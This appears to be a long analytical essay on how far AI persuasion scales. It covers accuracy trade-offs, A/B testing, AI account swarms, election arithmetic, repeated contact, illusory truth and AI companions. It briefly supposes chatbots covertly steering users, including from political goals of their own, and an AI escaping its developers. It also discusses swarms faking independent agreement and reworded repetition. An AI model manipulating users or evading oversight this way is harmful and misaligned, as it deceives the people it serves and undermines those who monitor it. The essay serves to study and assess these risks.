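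The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across the whole study, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other instructions and 62% when it concentrated on facts. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined every feature that raised persuasion:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
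|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation in the average condition and 6.6 in the most persuasive one. At the higher rate, a million conversations would contain more than six million inaccurate claims. The inaccuracy apparently wasn't what persuaded people, since when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

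Learning outside a survey is harder, because nobody rates their opinion before and after. A campaign can still send two messages to random groups and compare the results. By a standard rule of thumb, each group needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who support the candidate and d is the difference the campaign hopes to detect. If support is near one half, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes 40,000 people per message. Detecting a tenth of a point takes 4 million. Only an operator with millions of contacts can find improvements that small, so scale can raise the effect of each contact as well as the number of contacts. Large human campaigns already have this advantage when they test adverts and text messages. They lack it for conversations, where every canvasser improvises.

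The limiting factor is then how well an operator can measure influence. Ballots are secret, so the operator has to rely on polls, clicks or how convinced people say they feel, and that last measure is a poor guide to how much they were influenced. If a system optimizes for clicks, running experiments faster will mostly make it better at attracting clicks rather than at changing votes.

### Many accounts with one aim

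Copies of an AI system can also work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same text on a schedule, which made them easy to spot.

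People judge what is true or normal partly by how many others seem to think so, but agreement among a hundred strangers is good evidence only if they reached their views separately. Unlike a single debater, a swarm of AI accounts can fake that independence. Each post may be ordinary, so a limit on how persuasive any single message can be does not limit this kind of influence in the same way.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to apparent agreement from AI systems. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants joined a dialogue in which a second AI agent either accepted the persuader's argument or held out. Participants' attitudes changed more when the second agent gave way, with a noticeable jump at the turn where it did. Adding more agents was not enough on its own, because the effect depended on the roles they played. A thousand accounts that repeat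 a slogan may therefore persuade people much less than a few that appear to change their minds.

AI agents seem to coordinate with little effort. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users with profiles from real Twitter accounts. In the simplest version, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents shared it, and in the third they met regularly to discuss results and vote on strategy. Knowing who their teammates were led to almost as much coordination as meeting and voting. The campaigners reshared one another's posts, their messages grew more alike, and the hashtag spread sooner.

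But the audience in that simulation also consisted of language models, so the simulation doesn't show whether humans would believe the campaign. In the best-known real case, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large human-operated campaign on Twitter around the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues point to the cost and slow pace of human labour, which AI could remove. That may be part of the explanation, but the figures suggest that the agency was short of readers more than posts, and posting more would not have helped much if the same few people had seen it.

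Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect operations to combine humans and AI first, with humans supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI supplying volume and translation. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment that detected no loss of credibility.

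Their paper concerns Africa, where limited internet access restricts direct reach. About 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news across the 38 African countries in one survey. But many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders are online, and they pass on what they read. A false impression of public opinion could spread from a few thousand people online to a radio programme, whose listeners could not see that the accounts behind it looked suspicious. The eventual audience may therefore be larger than the number of people reached directly.

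### Spread from person to person

Influence could grow faster than the number of contacts only if people pass ideas on to others. If each person who adopts an idea passes it to R others on average, and a rival idea with AI help reaches 1.1 × R, the rival has 1.1ⁿ times as many new adopters after n rounds. Kokotajlo's 10% gain therefore produces a nearly sevenfold lead after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), whatever the value of R.

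A lead of that size matters only if the idea is spreading in the first place. If R is 0.5, each original adopter leads to a total of two adopters, counting themselves, and a 10% improvement in R raises the total to 2.2. The sevenfold lead in the twentieth round matters little, because by then fewer than one person per hundred thousand original adopters is still passing on either idea. If R is 0.9, the same improvement raises the total from 10 to 100. If R is above 1, the idea reaches more people each round until it starts to run out of new people. A 10% improvement can therefore make almost no difference or be decisive, depending on how close R already is to 1. Most political messages are probably well below 1, since people pass on only a small part of what they read.

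The calculation also assumes that the 10% advantage applies in every round, which is doubtful when humans pass the message on. The AI systems that beat the elite debaters did so largely because they could produce so much information so quickly, and someone repeating the conclusion to a friend cannot do that. If so, the AI improves only the first step, and the lead stays at 10%. For the advantage to compound, the AI has to take part in each exchange, for example by coaching every new convert or editing what they write.

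*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models the second possibility with a simulated network in which some users always have a language model edit their posts. The more the editing pushed opinions in one direction, the further the network's long-run average opinion moved that way. But the simulated users' opinions followed a mathematical rule, and real people may be more stubborn.

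There is less evidence from humans. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people talked with a chatbot and then with each other. Chatbots that expressed an opinion affected both the participants' views and how they talked in the later conversations. The experiment was too small to show how many of their conversation partners the participants would have persuaded, and that number determines whether an idea spreads or dies out.

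### What scale could do in an election

The effect of reach alone is easiest to see in an election. In a simplified calculation of aggregate influence, the change in a candidate's vote share is the effect of a contact, multiplied by the share of voters contacted and the share of the effect that lasts until polling day.

If a conversation makes 3 more people in every 100 support the candidate, the campaign reaches 5% of voters, and 40% of the effect persists, support shifts by 3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06 percentage points. In a country with 100 million voters, that is 60,000 votes, which would change only an extremely close result. If the campaign reaches 50% of voters, the shift is 0.6 points, or 600,000 votes. If the voters gained come directly from the opposing candidate, the gap between the two closes by twice as much.

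These assumptions are moderately favourable to the persuader. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But the experiment measured how people rated the candidates, and fewer people would probably change their vote. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign adverts move vote choice by only 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect is 0.7 points instead of 3, reaching half the electorate produces a shift of 0.14 points.

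The 40% figure comes from measurements after about a month, but in the study of expert persuaders only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, the 0.6-point shift would shrink to about 0.2, so an operator would want most of the conversations to take place in the final weeks. Rival campaigns would also be active then and would cancel out some of the influence.

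The example also shows that a ceiling on persuasion matters little to a campaign with a small audience but a good deal to one that already reaches everyone. Reaching 50% of voters instead of 5% multiplies the shift by ten, far more than any plausible gain in persuasive skill. Reaching every voter gives a shift of 1.2 points under the same assumptions. After that, an operator can gain only by making each contact more effective or by contacting the same people again.

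### Who already has an audience

Critics of the scale argument can say that campaigns are limited by how many people they can reach and how much attention those people give them, since anyone with an internet connection has long been able to publish far more than others will read. Hackenburg and colleagues call this limit perhaps the most important constraint on their own results.

The Meta adverts suggest that even the 5% reach in the election example would be ambitious. At the response rate Chen and colleagues recorded, every adult would have to see the advert about six times and be as likely to respond the last time as the first. An ordinary campaign could not reach 50% through conversations.

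Companies that run popular chatbots already have the kind of audience that cost Chen and colleagues between $2 and $4 per conversation to reach. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and announced 1.2 billion that September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. These people open the conversation themselves, often many times a week, and many are used to asking a chatbot for information and advice.

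Not everyone who uses a chatbot is exposed to persuasion, though. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet hears no argument about tax policy, and even political conversations may not persuade anyone. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares models that discussed a topic normally with models instructed to argue for one side. The models that argued for a side clearly shifted people's opinions, whether the side was liberal or conservative. Ordinary discussion did not move people towards the model's own political leaning, and the result was precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

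Suppose 1% of the 1.2 billion users ask about an election in a given week, and the chatbot has instructions to favour one side. If its answers shift support by 3 percentage points and 40% of that effect remains after a month, about 144,000 of those 12 million people would then support that side when they otherwise would not have. They would be spread over many countries. Treating all 1.2 billion users as targets gives 14.4 million, a hundred times too many. The 1% is a guess, and it would probably be higher in one country just before a vote.

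The number of targets can change much faster than the number of users. A company could turn its chatbot's users into targets by changing the chatbot's hidden instructions, without buying adverts. A government could do the same by putting pressure on the company, as could an intruder who gained control of the system. Chen and colleagues warn about intruders in the 2026 study because people increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on politics. A chatbot could also target users without instructions from anyone, if training had left it with political goals of its own.

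Companies have begun to sell access to this audience too. OpenAI said in 2026 that its advertising pilot had reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. An advert is much less persuasive than a chatbot that argues for the advertiser, but it lets campaigns buy some of the attention they could not attract themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred safeguards suit this situation fairly well. Only a few companies have audiences of this size, so auditors know where to look, and they can ask a chatbot the same political question thousands of times to see whether it favours a side. Kokotajlo's collective of millions would be far more dangerous inside one of these products than outside it, because an AI system that escaped its developers and ran on rented computers would have to find its own audience, with the same response rates and prices as everyone else.

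## Repeated contact and whether its effects add up

A campaign that has already reached everyone can still contact the same people again. Human persuaders rarely do this many times because it is expensive and they lose patience, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list as a human weakness. Talking to a million people for 14 minutes a week would take more than 6,000 full-time canvassers. A chatbot could do it for about $50,000 a week, at the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid for computing. How much this matters depends on accumulation, meaning how much the total effect on one person grows over repeated contacts.

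Writers on persuasion often run together four things that repeated contact can involve:

- Repeating one message makes a claim familiar, and people tend to rate familiar claims as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.
- A sequence of different arguments gives a person new reasons each time.
- Gradual commitment leads a person through small steps, each of which makes the next seem reasonable.
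- Persistence of a single effect adds nothing by itself, but a persuader whose effects vanished overnight would have to start again at every contact.

### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose each contact moves a person's opinion by e points, and a share r of all the movement so far survives until the next contact. The total just after contact number n is

Aₙ = e + r × Aₙ₋₁ = e × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

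As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches e / (1 − r). If e is 3 points, the result depends heavily on r:

| Number of contacts | Total shift if 40% survives between contacts | Total shift if 90% survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 26.4 |
| Limit | 5.0 | 30.0 |

If 40% of the effect survives from one contact to the next, the persuader gains almost nothing after the third contact. At 90%, the twentieth contact still adds something, and the total effect eventually approaches ten times that of one conversation.

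The value of r depends on the time between contacts. In the UK study of 19 models by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, so 0.4 is a plausible value for monthly conversations. If effects faded at a constant rate, r would be about 0.81 for weekly conversations and 0.97 for daily ones, and the totals would level off at about 16 and 100 points respectively. A daily chat surely does not move the average person from one end of a 100-point scale to the other, so the model must fail well before the total reaches 100 points.

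The model fails partly because it leaves out saturation. Someone who already agrees has little room to agree more. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who began relatively favourable. They suggest that the second group's lack of room to move may partly explain the difference. The model also leaves out boredom and resistance from people who notice that someone is trying to persuade them.

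Effects also don't fade at a constant rate. If 60% of what was left disappeared every month, only 1% would remain after five months, but the AI in the expert-persuader study kept 14% of its effect for five to ten months. Part of the effect apparently fades quickly while the rest lasts. If 14% of each 3-point shift stayed for good, a hundred conversations would leave a lasting shift of 42 points, assuming no saturation. Persistence also varies with the content. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, tracked people for 18 weeks after they discussed kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot. Most of the changes survived the first week, but how well they lasted after that depended on the kind of argument.

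### Repeating the same claim

In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, people read obscure statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Later they judge the truth of a mix of old and new statements, and they rate the ones they have already read as truer. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

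Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies of 31,184 people. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, they estimated that repeating a statement raises its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations, a small but reliable effect. The effect did not clearly differ between true and false statements. Knowing better seems to offer little protection, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports.

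The effect is much weaker when people are wary. For news headlines it was only 0.17. When people had to judge whether a statement was true on first reading, it fell to 0.10, which could be chance. When a statement was first shown with an indication that it was false, people later rated it as less true than a new statement. Repetition therefore seems to work better on people who read a claim in passing than on people who ask a chatbot whether it is true.

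Most studies repeat a statement only once or a few times. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) tested up to 27 repetitions. In its second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements and rated their truth a week later on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times shown | Average truth rating |
|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
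| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing raised the rating by 0.62, and the next 26 together raised it by 0.61. Beyond nine showings, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the effect levels off. But all the showings took place in one session of about an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a weekly reminder over a year. Hassan and Barber mention preliminary results in which repetitions spread over time worked better.

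Repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit scheme repeated one claim up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. Advertising research has also found that attitudes become more favourable up to about ten exposures and then less so.

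AI could make people less likely to become suspicious of repeated claims. Ye and colleagues found that rewording a statement while keeping its meaning had at least as large an effect as repeating it word for word. A language model can reword a claim in many ways, and a network of accounts can spread the versions among apparently unrelated speakers. That would hide the repetition, but its effect would probably still level off as the repetitions increased.

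### How long one conversation lasts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report unusually persistent effects. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

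The chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness when they had rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the leniency conversations fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat and were 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had a conversation that pushed them towards strictness, and their ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the chat and were 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

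Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes did grow, but in both directions the change between the second and third ratings was small enough to be chance. It is safer to conclude that the effect did not noticeably fade. In the model, that means an r close to 1 over two weeks, which would allow effects to add up a great deal.

The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, so some of the change may not be due to persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out. But the neutral chats are a weak check, because their average mixes high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Pushing some people away from the middle would have been a better test. Views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved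 also changed less consistently, and an early overall shift had disappeared by the follow-up.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that discussed pets. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the influence. If so, resistance might build slowly, since people can hardly resist influence they haven't noticed. However, each person discussed each act only once, so the study measures whether the effects last, not whether they add up.

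### Weekly conversations on one topic

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,080 conversations from Talk2AI, an Italian project in which 770 adults each talked with one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person talked with the same model once a week for four weeks about the same topic, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After every session, people rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

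Participants' convictions mostly stayed the same, which Carrillo and colleagues call "longitudinal inertia". People who started out highly convinced rarely changed much. Participants' ratings of how much their opinions had changed varied more, and were higher among those who trusted language models more. So people sometimes felt that a conversation had influenced them while remaining just as sure of their original position.

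This isn't strong evidence for a ceiling, because the models weren't trying to persuade anyone. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), each model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject, but none to argue for a position. The website also encouraged people to challenge the model. Only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered completed everything and passed the quality checks, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left.

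The main analysis does not estimate how much each session added to the one before, and the project had no comparison group that went without AI. Talk2AI shows that four weeks of argumentative chat does not necessarily weaken people's convictions, but it leaves open whether four weeks of deliberate persuasion would.

### When earlier contacts change later ones

Earlier conversations may make later ones more persuasive, whereas the simple model gives every contact the same effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made an AI adviser more persuasive but made no such difference for human advisers. An AI could therefore gain influence by being useful for months, then use it on one important question. A limit on what it can achieve in a first conversation would be a poor guide to its influence in that later one.

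People might also come to rely on the system. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake and then discussed them with a chatbot, which argued with them if they were wrong. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average during the sessions, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The study is small and its chatbot was correcting errors, but it suggests that dependence could build up over repeated conversations even if changes in particular beliefs don't, and people who have stopped checking claims are easier to mislead.

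In gradual commitment, the requests grow while the effect of each conversation can stay the same. If a person will agree to anything slightly beyond what they have already done, each request can stay within the limit on a single conversation, and the last can still be something they would have refused at the start. Investment fraudsters use this method when they ask for a small deposit, show a false profit and then ask for more. It is perhaps the most serious challenge to the self-interest condition, since the person never has to agree to an obviously bad deal.

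There is little evidence that AI is better than people at escalating commitment. In the fundraising experiment, participants rated the AI 12.6 points out of 100 higher than the professional canvassers on this technique. But they also rated it higher on all six other persuasive techniques, so the rating may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

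### A month of opposing television

People's exposure to chatbots in experiments is short compared with their exposure to the media. In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what sustained exposure does to people with firm views. They began with roughly 800 registered voters who regularly watched Fox News and hardly ever watched CNN. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the voters reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans.

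Broockman and Kalla assigned more than 300 of these viewers to switch to CNN. They paid them $15 an hour to watch for up to seven hours a week and used paid quizzes to check that they were paying attention, according to News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes?* (2022). Over a month, that is up to 28 hours, as much time as 120 conversations in the expert-persuader study.

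The switchers came to like Donald Trump less than those who kept watching Fox, rated Republican politicians lower and were more supportive of voting by mail. But CJR reports no shift in which party they identified with, or in their attitudes to race, climate change and policing. According to Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the researchers explain the changes by saying that each network selectively reports information that helps its own side. CNN viewers would then have learned things that Fox had left out.

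Both camps can use this result. Watching 28 hours over a month changed committed partisans' views of their own president during an election campaign, but left their party loyalty and several of their core attitudes intact. The result is an imperfect guide to AI. CNN was not trying to convert these viewers in particular and, unlike a chatbot, could not answer their objections. But the viewers were paid to watch, and few people would choose to spend seven hours a week with a source they distrust.

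### Whether a limit on one conversation limits a hundred

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is a limit to how far any persuader can move someone in one conversation. If r is below 1, the combined effect of a hundred conversations is also limited, but that limit can be many times higher. With r at 0.9, it is ten times the limit for one conversation. The ceiling argument does not constrain r, so on its own it cannot show that the limit for repeated conversations is low.

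Irreducible error also weakens the argument here. Suppose a request has a 5% chance of success, and whether it succeeds depends only on luck, such as the person's mood that day. If the luck is independent each time, someone who asks 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one yes. The more an outcome depends on chance, the more a persuader gains by trying again. One yes is enough if the request is to open a malicious attachment or approve a payment.

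Defenders of the ceiling can answer that most refusals come from people's values, interests and habits, not from chance. These will be the same tomorrow, so the hundredth attempt meets the same obstacle as the first. This is reasonable and probably true of most important requests. But the argument now depends on how stable people are instead of on randomness, and that stability needs its own evidence.

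Their best argument is that people settle and push back. Suppose someone will move at most M points on an issue, and each contact moves them a fixed fraction of the distance that remains. The total then levels off at

e / (1 − r + r × e / M)

With e at 3, r at 0.9 and M at 10, the total effect levels off at about 8 points instead of 30. High persistence brings the person close to M but never past it. The flattening truth ratings and the Fox viewers' unchanged party loyalty both fit this model. People can also resist by distrusting a source that keeps returning to one subject, talking to friends who disagree, or closing the app.

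The answer is convincing for issues people have had years to form a view on, where M is probably small. It is weaker for questions they have barely considered, such as whether a new technology is safe or which company to trust with their data. M may be large for these questions, and many important decisions are of this kind. People can also settle on the view a persuader gave them, as seems to have happened for at least two weeks with the moral ratings in Hong Kong.

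The evidence makes it implausible that the effects of repeated conversations add up without limit. But it does not establish that a hundred conversations would persuade people little more than one would, because none of these experiments had an AI deliberately argue for the same position with the same people over many sessions.

### What a decisive trial would measure

Such a trial is feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes one with roughly the right design, although it studied AI that flatters its users. The researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI, and those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks.

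A trial to test whether effects add up would need groups with no contact, groups with one persuasive conversation, and groups with 20 or more. Some people in the last condition should hear the same argument repeatedly and others a new argument each time, to separate the effect of familiarity from that of new reasons. Researchers would also have to vary the gap between sessions and measure opinions immediately before and after each one. The change within a session gives e, and the loss between sessions gives r. Tracking both would show whether the effects were levelling off, whether people were resisting, or whether they were becoming easier to persuade.

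Another group should talk with trained humans on the same schedule. The ceiling argument compares AI with people, and a human might gain just as much influence by talking to someone 20 times. If the two did equally well, AI's advantage would be that its conversations cost less, not that their effects add up more.

The trial would also have to measure behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that, across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. Repeating facts might therefore shift survey answers steadily without changing what people do. The researchers would need to offer participants real choices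 that require some personal sacrifice, and measure those choices again several months after the last session.

A study could detect strong accumulation with few participants. In the model, ten conversations produce 5 points if r is 0.4 and 19.5 if it is 0.9. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, about 70 people per group would be enough to distinguish these results, while detecting a difference of 2 points would take 3,600 per group. Keeping people in the study would be harder. At Talk2AI's completion rate, researchers would have to recruit about 240 people per group to finish with 70, and those who left might be the ones who resisted most. The researchers would have to follow up everyone they had assigned, including people who stopped talking to the AI, because leaving is one of the main ways people limit a persuader's influence.

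## Influence through long-running relationships with AI companions

People find it harder to end a friend's influence than a stranger's. An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to for company, emotional support or romance, often for months. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai exist for this purpose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight percent did so weekly and 4% daily. Many more people used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for this than companion apps.

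These relationships could give an AI relational influence, which depends on a person's trust in or attachment to the source, beyond the content of what it says. In principle it is simple to measure:

relational influence = effect of a message from a familiar source − effect of the same message from a stranger

If a companion persuades someone with an argument that would have worked just as well from a new chatbot, the relationship did not contribute to the persuasion.

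### What a relationship adds

People check claims less when they trust the source, and often take a friend's word where they would ask a stranger for evidence. A persuader who knows someone can also better choose which reasons to give and when to give them, and people volunteer most of that knowledge about themselves. According to social penetration theory, which Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, people grow close by telling each other more about themselves, including more private things. Each disclosure therefore deepens the bond and gives a persuader more information to use.

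Saying no to a friend is also harder. People may go along with a request they would refuse from a salesperson, to avoid a quarrel or losing the friendship. They also ask friends for advice, and someone who asks a question has usually decided to take the answer seriously. Most people discount adverts, which arrive uninvited.

A relationship with an AI companion could make each conversation more persuasive, make the effect last longer and bring the person back without any spending on adverts. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations in which the person and the AI have no prior relationship, so it is of little use for judging these possibilities.

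Attachment, reliance and steering are easy to confuse. Attachment is an emotional bond with the AI, and people who have one may miss it or feel sad when a conversation ends. Reliance means depending on the AI for advice, information or help with decisions. Steering means that the AI moves a person towards someone else's goal, such as its owner's, an advertiser's or its own. People can be attached to an AI or rely on it without being steered. Evidence of attachment or reliance therefore shows that a persuader would have something to exploit, but not that exploiting it would work.

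### A month with a warmer or colder AI

Kirk and colleagues ran the most careful trial of attachment. They varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship by means of a steering vector, which turns a trait up or down inside the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a list, v, that corresponds to a trait, and add a multiple of it to the model's internal state, h:

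h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the direction and strength of the change in the model's behavior. At +1 the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in the user as a friend would. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved normally. Adjusting λ gives finer control than written instructions and is harder for users to override.

The 2,028 adults each talked with one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Most participants (89%) finished. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

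| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Felt that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Relied on it between conversations | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable disclosing personal things | +2.5 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wanted AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
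| Felt that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Believed that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

People found the warm versions less appealing over time but grew more attached to them. The warm versions' lead over the cold ones in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose each week in every group, and faster in the warm ones, although people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

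Attachment rose with warmth only up to a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Similarly, *CompanionSim (2026)* found that Americans in its sample trusted simulated chatbots slightly less when the chatbots behaved like companions, although men and younger participants showed no clear effect. Attachment may therefore have a ceiling too, but ordinary products are already fairly near the peak. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of 0.28.

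The trial came closest to showing a change of mind in participants' beliefs about AI consciousness, which shifted after a month of conversations but not detectably after a single one. The relationship may not explain this shift, because the warm versions claimed to have feelings and experiences, and a stranger who made the same claims as often might also have been convincing. People who think an AI can suffer may object to monitoring it, retraining it or switching it off, and Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards depend on people who are willing to do those things.

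The trial varied the AI's manner but did not test whether a warm AI could persuade people to support a cause. It also mostly compared a warm AI with a cold one, and those comparisons do not show how the effects of a month with a companion differ from those of a month without AI.

### Familiarity, memory and heavy use

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested part of the common assumption that a companion gains its influence by knowing its user. Its 992 participants asked a language model for advice about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model started afresh each day, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had a profile of the user drawn from a long survey.

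Participants noticed the personalisation but felt no closer to the personalised versions. Their closeness to the model and their sense that it was competent and useful grew from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups. At first, they were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model which already knows things about someone may seem presumptuous before the two have built any rapport. Over the sessions, participants in every group became more willing to take the model's advice.

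The last session tested participants' judgement by asking them to suggest unusual uses for a household object. They believed that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. The AI offered ideas, some of which were impossible. People with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. By then everyone had spent five days with their model, so the test cannot show whether familiarity had made them all less critical.

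Personalisation through memory also made little difference to most outcomes in the steering-vector trial. Participants whose model had no memory still rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a friendly manner may be enough to make people feel that a system knows them. These results weaken one of the main reasons to expect companions to be unusually persuasive, which is that they know their users. However, the trial's few days of notes are far less than a companion could collect in a year.

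Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.ai. Of these, 110 then began weekly conversations with a plain chatbot built for the study, and 84 were still taking part in the fourth week. Participants' opinions of their own companion predicted their opinions of the new chatbot, and their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week.

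If that result holds, some of the attachment comes from the user's habits and expectations, and users could transfer it to a new chatbot within weeks. An operator would not need to spend years building each relationship. But the study did not randomly assign participants or measure persuasion, and people who answer the same questionnaire about two chatbots may drift towards their usual answers.

The trials also involve much less contact than real companionship can. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day. The paper cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones.

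In a month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, less social and more emotionally dependent on it, after adjustment for their starting levels. The link was strongest for dependence, though average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have led to longer use rather than resulted from it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

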